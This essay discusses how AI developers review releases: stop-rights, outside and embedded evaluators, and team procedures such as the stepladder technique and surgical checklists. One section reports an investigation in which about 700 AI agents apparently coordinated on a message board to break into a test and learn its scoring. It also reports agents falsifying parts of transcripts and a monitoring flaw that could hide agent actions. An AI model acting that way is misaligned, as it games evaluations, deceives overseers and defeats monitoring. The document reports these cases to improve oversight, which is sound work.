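Giving more people the right to stop a system can make the system harder to run. A single person in charge can decide quickly, and everyone knows whom to hold responsible if the decision is wrong. That person can also reject weak objections before they delay a release. Outsiders could not tell who had approved the GPT-4o update, and that confusion is harder to avoid when a committee makes the decision.

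Research on teams gives only limited support to this view. *Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness* (Greer, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of 54 studies covering 13,914 teams. Hierarchy here means differences in power or status between members, not the sequence of approvals in Sah and Stiglitz's model. Teams with more hierarchy performed slightly worse (a correlation of −0.08) and were slightly less viable (−0.11). Greater potential for conflict between members accounted for the effect.

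The effect on performance is small. If hierarchy and performance are both normally distributed, a team with more hierarchy than the median has about a 47% chance of performing better than the median team. The studies covered team effectiveness in general, and a team could work together smoothly while missing many faults.

Greer and colleagues found that hierarchy did more harm in teams whose members had different skills, as members of a mixed oversight team do. But it was more helpful when the task was ambiguous, as overseeing AI can be, since it is often unclear whether a system's odd behaviour is a fault. They had expected hierarchy to improve performance by improving coordination, but found little support for this apart from the result for ambiguous tasks.

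The need for speed is a better reason to let one person stop a system alone than to require that person to be senior. During an incident, the engineer on call can stop a run sooner than an executive who first has to wake up and read a summary. There is a stronger case for requiring seniority to restart a run, because there is usually more time and someone has to weigh the delay against the risk.

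A company can combine the two by letting any reviewer pause a release and having a lead decide whether to resume it. In the example of three equally skilled reviewers, they would pause 78.4% of faulty releases and 27.1% of sound ones. If the lead then upheld 80% of the justified pauses and 20% of the needless ones, the company would stop 63% of faulty releases and 5% of sound ones. A majority vote would stop only 35% of faulty releases and 3% of sound ones.

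The result depends on how well the lead can tell a good objection from a bad one. A lead who upheld half of the good objections and half of the bad ones would stop 39% of faulty releases and 14% of sound ones, catching barely more faults than a majority vote but raising many more false alarms. A lead who upheld objections from senior reviewers and dismissed those from junior ones could do just as badly, unless the senior reviewers were right more often.

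## What outside evaluators add, and what limits them

An outside evaluator can say some things an employee would keep quiet about. The developer can't dismiss evaluators or pass them over for promotion, and it has usually asked for their opinion, so they don't have to wonder whether it is their place to object. But they see only what the developer shows them, know less about its systems than its staff do, and usually can't stop a release or a run.

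Outside evaluators also have something to lose, because the developer can decline to invite them back. In an earlier example, a junior engineer kept quiet about a fault because they expected to gain 8 points by reporting it and lose 10. Suppose an outside evaluator also expects to gain 8 points, but sees a 5% chance that a harsh report would end the team's access to future models. If that access is worth 100 points to the team, the expected loss is 5 points and the evaluator reports the fault. If the team depends on one or two developers, access might be worth 300 points. The expected loss is then 15 points, and the evaluator keeps quiet or softens the report.

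### Four kinds of access

METR (2026) published its short pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. METR had access to the final model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

A test like METR's shows little of what happens inside OpenAI. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol through an outside connection and could not see the company's internal network. Agents running on the model took part in the July incident at Hugging Face, and an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board a month before METR published its post.

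Evaluators can also review a company's own account of its risks. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR read the unredacted report and considered, among other things, whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for the redactions. For an earlier review, in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

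A reviewer with this access can tell readers whether the unpublished evidence supports the published claims. But the company decides which claims to make, and the review may not cover everything the company leaves out. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, which it only summarised. In its review, METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold the underlying evidence.

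Outside incident investigators work out what happened after something has gone wrong. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months, so they have more time to learn how it operates and follow up on unexpected findings. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said it had given six METR employees this kind of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

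| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release test (METR at OpenAI, June 2026) | The model, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to some questions | A post that OpenAI had to approve |
| Review of a risk report (METR at Anthropic, March 2026) | The unredacted report and some other non-public evidence | A review that also assessed the redactions |
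| Incident investigation (METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026) | Records of about 1,300 agents and their messages, plus conversations with nine researchers | A report from which OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Embedded team (METR at Anthropic, from October 2026) | Internal tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions |

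None of these evaluators has a publicly known right to stop a release or a run. They must persuade the developer or pressure it by publishing, so the right to publish matters more to them than to an employee who can stop a run.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. The three took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

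OpenAI published its own report the same day. That report drew partly on the outside investigators' work, and they had not seen it in advance, so it is hard to say which findings were theirs alone. Their clearest contribution was checking how complete the evidence was. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, or records of what individual agents did and thought. It had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators asked how OpenAI had built the collection and pointed out its limits. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board.

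The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If they had accepted the first collection, they would have seen only about a fifth of the transcripts they finally reviewed, the ones OpenAI already associated with the break-in.

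The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers. The investigators also estimated that agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, which would make such records less reliable for oversight.

The three investigators did not have time to read all the transcripts closely. Even if each had read for ten hours a day, they would have had about eight minutes per transcript, and many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, so the investigators may have shared some of its blind spots.

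They also lacked context. Until their third visit, they thought a word in the agents' messages meant a phase of a project, when it was an agent's name. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. These were about the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and the influence of the test itself. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, own investigation and planned remedies, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

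None of the seven questions was about what people at OpenAI had noticed or whom they had told. Staff might have been more open with outsiders about these things, since outsiders were neither their superiors nor their colleagues.

The terms for publication were also a compromise. OpenAI let the investigators describe their remit in general terms but could remove any other non-public information. Their private report had over 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

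Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this worry affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Their admission is unusually direct evidence that outsiders also weigh the downsides of speaking up, although it doesn't show what they would otherwise have written.

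### Embedded teams at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had begun a separate trial of embedded evaluation on 21 July, the day it announced its agents' role in the incident. According to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for three weeks to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had people accompany them and did not let their devices leave the building.

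METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose anything it removed, so readers can't tell how much the public version leaves out.

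Anthropic's terms for METR are more generous. Anthropic staff may share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public what kind of information was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

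The same report describes three levels of outside access at Anthropic, and only METR has the highest so far. At the lowest level, evaluators such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Less access may be enough for a narrow question, but it leaves the biology experts with weaker rights than the safety researchers. A biological fault that Anthropic doesn't want to discuss may therefore become public only if METR's team reports it.

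The four organisations in the programme OpenAI announced on 16 November are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes further terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Requiring confirmation helps keep rumours out of the findings, but a worried employee without documents would need OpenAI's help to get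 a warning published.

The other three agreements are also narrow. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's tests of model behaviour and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which he regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator.

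In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors couldn't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. The pilot runs into 2027, so its findings can't yet settle the matter.

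### What happens when a company chooses its auditor

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors may investigate and often approves their team members. The magazine isn't a neutral critic, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. But there is evidence from another industry that such arrangements can distort audits.

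Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

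The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped. AI evaluation also differs from these audits. METR says it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although it accepts model access and free use from developers. Nobody has accused it of the kind of false reporting that was common in Gujarat. But a developer that can choose its evaluators and refuse future access still has some of the power the plants had over their auditors. Having a public body assign evaluators to developers would remove part of this power, even if the developers kept some control over confidential information.

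Repeat measurements would be harder to use for AI models because a model's danger, unlike the amount of smoke from a chimney, has no single true value. For some tasks, a second team could test the evaluators' skill as well as their honesty by planting known weaknesses in a copy of a monitoring system and counting how many the evaluators report.

### Leaks, small teams and shared views

Developers worry that evaluators could pass trade secrets to competitors. This concern is reasonable, particularly when an evaluator works with several rivals, as METR does. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of its staff. METR has also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.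 Evaluators can reduce the risk further by working on the developer's devices, but this makes them more dependent on the developer.

Some critics think the teams are too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the placement of examiners inside big banks, but Krell says those teams are larger than METR's and rotate.

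Control over what is examined matters as much as the number of evaluators, because even a small team can detect widespread problems if it chooses the sample. Suppose a team can check a random 10% of a company's safety claims and recognises any false claim it checks. It would have a 10% chance of finding a single false claim, but a 65% chance of finding at least one if there were ten. If the company chose the 10%, the team might find none.

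The evaluators also come from a small group. METR took part in every arrangement in the table, and the people it sends are mostly safety researchers. They may share assumptions with the developers' safety staff and miss faults that a doctor or a social worker would recognise. Commercial ties can bring evaluators even closer to developers. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator that might sell itself to a developer would have a reason not to annoy that developer.

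Using several organisations helps only if their blind spots differ. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says it wants assessors with "diverse expertise and approaches". The first four assessors use different methods, but all specialise in studying AI systems. Adding clinicians or fraud investigators would do more to catch faults in how people use ChatGPT.

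Embedded evaluators may also come to see the company as its staff do. After months in the same office, they may accept a certain risk as normal or give a friendly engineer the benefit of the doubt. This worry is plausible, but there is no direct evidence of it from AI companies so far. Rotating evaluators, as is done with bank examiners, would limit the problem, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems again, and the Hugging Face investigators needed three visits to understand one word. A company could instead keep a long-standing team and occasionally give the same evidence to newcomers. If the newcomers regularly objected to things the long-standing team had accepted, someone would need to find out whether that team understood the systems better or had become too used to what it saw.

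## Team procedures that bring objections out

Outside evaluators can raise objections that employees keep to themselves, but a developer can also change how its own staff review a system. Reviewers can write down their views before they talk, join the discussion one at a time, take turns arguing the other side, practise challenging their seniors, or work through a checklist. Researchers have tested most of these procedures on students or in hospitals, so the results are only a rough guide to how many AI faults a procedure would help reviewers catch.

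### Writing before talking

If reviewers write down their judgements before hearing anyone else's, earlier speakers have less influence on them. The procedure mainly helps with voice.

Collins's *Improving deliberation* describes a version of the Delphi method in which members give anonymous estimates over several rounds, without meeting, until they agree. Between rounds, a coordinator usually tells everyone the group's overall answer. Nobody knows whether an estimate came from a vice-president or a contractor, so rank has little influence.

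Delphi suits questions with a numerical answer, such as a sales forecast, better than a search for faults. Suppose five reviewers estimate the chance that a chatbot update has a serious fault. Four write 5% or 10%, but the fifth, a psychiatrist who has seen the chatbot encourage a delusion, writes 70%. If the coordinator reports only the median of 10%, the psychiatrist may lower the estimate, as nearly half of the medical reviewers in Teplitskiy and colleagues' experiment changed their scores. The group would agree but lose the most important observation. The coordinator should therefore pass on people's reasons as well as their numbers, and look into an extreme estimate before combining it with the others.

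### Joining the discussion one at a time

*The Stepladder Technique* (Rogelberg, Barnes-Farrell and Lowe, 1992) introduced a procedure that makes it hard for anyone to stay silent. Everyone first thinks about the problem alone. Two members then start the discussion. A third joins them and presents their own ideas before hearing what the pair think, and the three talk it over. A fourth member then does the same. The group can't make its final decision until everyone has joined.

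The technique could also help with acceptance, because colleagues hear each person's view before the group has influenced it and may find it easier to tell who knows most.

In the 1992 experiment, groups of four imagined they had survived a plane crash in winter and ranked 12 salvaged items by importance for survival. The researchers compared the rankings with those of wilderness experts. The group's ranking was better than its best member's own ranking in 56% of stepladder groups, but in only 13% of groups that talked in the usual way.

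In *Extending the Stepladder Technique*, Rogelberg and O'Connor (1998) repeated the exercise with 208 students in 52 groups and let the groups decide how long to spend on each stage. This time, 62% of stepladder groups and 23% of ordinary groups outscored their best member. The best members averaged about 58 out of 100 in both kinds of group. Ordinary groups scored 53.7 together, so they lost some of what their best member knew, while stepladder groups scored 59.1.

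All the students had ranked the items privately beforehand, and those in ordinary groups had a copy of their own answers during the discussion. Writing down answers first was therefore not enough to ensure that groups used their best member's knowledge. It may still have helped, but the experiment couldn't test this because every group did it.

In *Using the stepladder technique to improve team performance*, 160 management students did a similar exercise about a moon landing, and the stepladder groups again made better decisions. But Winquist and Franz (2008) report "a series of failed replications" in *Does the Stepladder Technique improve group decision making?*. Rogelberg helped run two of the three successful experiments. The technique may work only under some conditions, or the early results may have been partly luck, so a company should not count on gains as large as those in 1998.

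### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A team can appoint a devil's advocate so that at least one person has permission to object. Earlier experiments gave this role to an AI, with weak results. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues studied whether it matters if human objectors believe what they say.

Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered a compensation case and learned that two other people, like them, favoured a low payment. A third person, B, either agreed or argued for a high payment. Some participants learned that B sincerely held the opposing view, and others that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The researchers scripted the same arguments for the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

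The devil's advocate seemed mainly to make people think of more support for the view they already held. In a follow-up published in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, and sincere dissent again worked better than a devil's advocate.

In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so a dissenter can free others to disagree even when the dissenter is wrong. In an AI review, one engineer's mistaken objection might therefore encourage a colleague to mention a real fault.

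These experiments measured the thoughts people had, and having more thoughts does not always lead to a better decision. A manager can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but can read the written judgements, find the reviewer with the most serious doubts, and ask that person to speak early.

An assigned critic may still be useful when all the written judgements are favourable. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but identified better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, which sets a plan against a complete counter-plan. Both methods organise dissent, so the comparison doesn't show whether either is better than ordinary discussion.

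### Teaching people to challenge a superior

Crew resource management, a kind of training developed in aviation, teaches crews to share information and question one another regardless of rank. One of its tools is the two-challenge rule. In the army aviation version that Guttman describes in *Video Transcript*, a crew member who sees an unsafe action points it out, and does so again if there is no response. If there is still no response, that crew member may take over the other person's critical duties.

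Hospitals use a milder version of the pilots' rule. *Tool*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), tells staff to voice a concern at least twice, then take it to a supervisor if the answer doesn't resolve it. The person they challenge must acknowledge the concern. Under the pilots' rule, the objector ends up in control of the aircraft, whereas a nurse who goes to a supervisor still has to persuade the supervisor.

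Trials of this kind of training have had mixed results. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, examined 14 attempts to help health-care staff speak up or feel safe doing so. In one, Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught the two-challenge rule to residents (doctors in specialist training) and tested in simulated cases whether they challenged other staff. The residents spoke up more effectively after the training. But the researchers had told them to expect chances to speak up, and their scores were much lower than the researchers had hoped.

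Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, randomly assigned 71 fully qualified anaesthesiologists to attend a 50-minute workshop either before or after a simulated operation. Those who attended beforehand were not significantly more likely to challenge a surgeon, a nurse or another anaesthesiologist. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and would probably have missed an increase from 50% to 65% in the share who spoke up.

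Only a quarter of the participants challenged the other anaesthesiologist, so equal rank did not make speaking up easy. The obstacles they mentioned most often included respect for experience and uncertainty about the problem.

Training may work better when it teaches people specifically how to challenge a superior. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) found that residents who had learned how to challenge a supervisor's decision did better in a simulated emergency than residents with only general teamwork training. If this carries over to AI companies, a junior tester would benefit more from rehearsing how to tell a particular kind of manager to stop a run than from a talk on open communication.

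Speakers also need to make clear that they are objecting. In *Facing hierarchy*, eight residents took part in a simulated birth in which their supervisor made a dangerous decision. Their responses included presenting clinical facts in a way that might sway the supervisor and merely reporting the facts. Similarly, if an engineer reports only that "the agent used an administrator account last night", colleagues may not realise that the engineer wants to stop the agent.

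*Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message* recommends training the people who receive objections as much as the people who raise them. Most of the other training in this section teaches people to speak up, which does little for a team whose main problem is that its leaders dismiss objections.

### When the leader asks for objections

A leader can also make it easier to speak up by inviting questions. Tschan, Timm-Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, studied a briefing in three Swiss hospitals. At a suitable moment during an operation, the lead surgeon paused, told the whole team how things stood, what came next and what might go wrong, and asked for questions or concerns. The briefing usually took 30 to 90 seconds.

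The researchers compared 165 operations before the change with 206 after it. Scrub technicians' ratings of how easily they could have spoken up rose from 5.9 to 6.3 on a seven-point scale. Ratings also rose by about 0.3 points among anaesthesia staff and circulators, who assist from outside the sterile area. Residents' ratings didn't change.

Residents' ratings were already high, so there may have been little room for improvement. Residents may also have been reluctant to admit that they hesitated, although the questionnaires were confidential. Other changes in the hospitals could have contributed to the results. The study also measured how people felt and did not count objections, and feelings can improve without a change in behaviour. In one trial in O'Donovan and McAuliffe's review, interns watched videos of senior doctors discussing their own difficulties with speaking up. The interns'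 attitudes to challenging seniors improved, but their behaviour in test exercises did not.

### The dispute over surgical checklists

Checklists help people notice steps they have forgotten, and pausing to go through one gives everyone a chance to speak. A 2009 study of the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist reported that complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%. Thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist or showed interest in it.

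Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, found no such improvement when a whole province adopted checklists. They compared outcomes from over 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the change. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both differences could be due to chance.

One explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without using the checklist properly. Ontario did not require team training, and its hospitals reported their own compliance, which was at least 98% after June 2010. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the mandatory checklist in only 39% of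 operations.

A rough calculation shows that poor use could explain the Ontario results. The 2009 study reported a 47% fall in deaths. If a properly used checklist has that effect, but teams use it properly in only 39% of operations, deaths would fall by 18% overall. The Ontario results are compatible with an overall fall of up to about 20%, but not with one close to 47%.

Another explanation is that the 2009 study overestimated the benefit. It compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, without a control group, and staff who knew researchers were watching may have taken more care. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* suggests that a change in hospital culture may have helped patients more than the checklist did. Urbach and colleagues also point out that most other studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive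 team training.

The two sides can't settle the matter with the Ontario data. Unless someone measures how teams use the checklist, its defenders can blame any poor result on poor use. A trial could introduce checklists at randomly chosen hospitals and send observers to see whether teams stop and talk. In AI reviews, a completed form is likewise weak evidence that anyone looked for a fault.

### A review team for an AI release

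A developer could combine several of these procedures, as in the design below for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The last column shows how well the evidence supports each step.

| Step | What the team does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Choose members | Match each likely kind of failure with someone who can recognise it | Studies of individual reviewers; inference for teams |
| Write | Everyone writes down findings before hearing anyone else's | Models and small experiments; mostly inference |
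| Speak | Reviewers present their own findings before the group reacts, and the lead speaks last | Conflicting trials of the stepladder; inference for the lead's place |
| Invite objections | The lead pauses and asks for concerns | Before-and-after study in surgery, based on staff ratings |
| Log and answer | Each objection gets a written answer, and a second challenge goes to someone higher up | Mixed trials of challenge training; inference for the log |
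| Pause | Any reviewer may pause the release, and someone outside the product team decides when to resume | Models only; inference |
| Learn from outcomes | The team checks which objections were right | Inference |

The company starts by listing possible failures. The chatbot might recommend a wrong dose, reassure someone who has taken an overdose, reveal health records, or give in when a user keeps asking for something dangerous. The company might therefore choose a pharmacist, an emergency doctor, a security engineer and a safety researcher. If two candidates would notice much the same things, it needs only one of them. The team lead should not be responsible for the launch date.

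Each reviewer writes, in separate entries, what they saw, what they think it means, what they want done and what they didn't check. Others can then connect facts that seem harmless on their own, and a reviewer who wants to stop the release has to say so.

For an important release, the team could use the full stepladder. The pharmacist and the safety researcher might begin, followed by the doctor, the security engineer and finally the lead. A small update may need only a round in which each person presents their findings. If all the reports are favourable, the lead can ask one reviewer to spend an hour looking for a reason to object. Any further checks should depend on what that reviewer finds, not on the fact that they objected.

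The log needs rules about who can close an objection. Suppose the pharmacist writes that the chatbot told two of 40 test users to double their next dose after missing one. An engineer has until Thursday to answer that the team has fixed the fault, that further tests found no problem, or that a named person accepts the risk. The objection stays open if the engineer doesn't reply. If the pharmacist rejects the answer in the log, the objection goes to a named executive outside the product team.

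Three months after the release, the team compares the log with the faults that users found. For each fault, it checks whether a reviewer had noticed it, logged it and received a proper answer. The team should also retest a random sample of the objections it dismissed, because otherwise it may never learn that some were right. These records gradually show who is reliable on which subjects, although a handful of cases is weak evidence about anyone.

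How the lead runs this meeting probably matters. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a study of simulated emergencies in which anaesthesia teams felt less psychologically safe when the person leading the review made negative judgements. A lead could therefore go through what happened before discussing whose decision was wrong.

### The three-person team again

In the invented team that corrected 33% of faults, the domain expert noticed 60% of faults but had a 50% chance of speaking up and a 50% chance of persuading the others. If better procedures raised both chances to 90%, the expert's chance of getting a fault corrected would rise from 12% to 39% (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8). The team would then correct about 53% of faults (1 − 0.61 × 0.85 × 0.90).

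The company could instead hire a second person like the lead, who notices 10% of faults and can get all of those corrected. The team would then correct about 40%. The better choice depends on how well the procedures work and how much the new person notices:

| Change | Faults corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Expert's voice and acceptance rise to 0.6 each | 37% |
| Second lead who notices 10% of faults | 40% |
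| Expert's voice and acceptance rise to 0.9 each | 53% |
| Second lead who notices 30% of faults | 53% |
| Second lead who notices 60% of faults | 73% |

A rise to 0.9 is optimistic, given the mixed results of the hospital trials. The procedures would have to raise each of the expert's chances to about 0.66 to do better than hiring a second lead who notices 10% of faults. Hiring is much more valuable if the new person has both the expert's knowledge and the lead's authority.

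Procedures also can't bring out an objection that nobody has. If the expert could not see a certain kind of fault, the team would correct 24% of those faults no matter how readily the expert spoke up. Adding a second lead would raise this to 31%.

A developer could measure the difference between an ordinary review and the new one by planting faults in releases and randomly assigning each release to one of the two. If the true catch rates were 33% and 53%, the developer would need about 95 planted faults in each kind of review for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and more if faults in the same release tended to be caught or missed together.

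### What the procedures cost

These procedures take time. In the 1998 experiment, stepladder groups used 88 person-minutes, not counting the time later members spent waiting, and ordinary groups used 50. If the later members could not have done other work while they waited, the stepladder total was about 105 person-minutes, more than twice that of an ordinary discussion. A company can spend that much time on a major release but not on every small update.

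More objections also mean more false alarms. Suppose the expert in the invented team wrongly suspects 10% of sound releases, and the others can't tell these objections from good ones. If the chance that the expert speaks up and the chance that the team accepts the objection each rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the team would hold up 8.1% of sound releases because of the expert, instead of 2.5%. In 1,000 releases, 100 of them faulty, the team would correct about 20 more faults and hold up as many as 50 more sound releases. The change would be worthwhile only if missing a fault is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a needless delay. Requiring evidence with each objection could improve this balance, but it would discourage people who have only a suspicion.

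Staff can follow any of these procedures without taking them seriously. Reviewers may copy last month's form, and engineers may answer every objection with "risk accepted". Managers could check a few answers each month to see whether anyone ran another test or changed the system. They should be careful with targets, because a team that must log five objections per release will log trivial ones to reach that number.

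Procedures that treat everyone equally can reduce the influence of the person who knows most. Anonymous estimates hide the pharmacist's expertise along with the manager's rank, and a vote lets three people who know little about doses overrule the pharmacist. Collins describes an opposite approach, the "dictator technique", in which the group discusses which member is best and then submits that person's estimate. The technique depends on choosing the right person, which new teams often find hard.

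A team can give everyone an equal chance to speak without giving every opinion equal weight. In Rogelberg and O'Connor's stepladder groups, the best member's score correlated strongly with the group's score (0.75), while in ordinary groups the correlation was almost zero (0.02). The ordinary groups had no rule about who spoke or when, and their best members had no more influence than anyone else.
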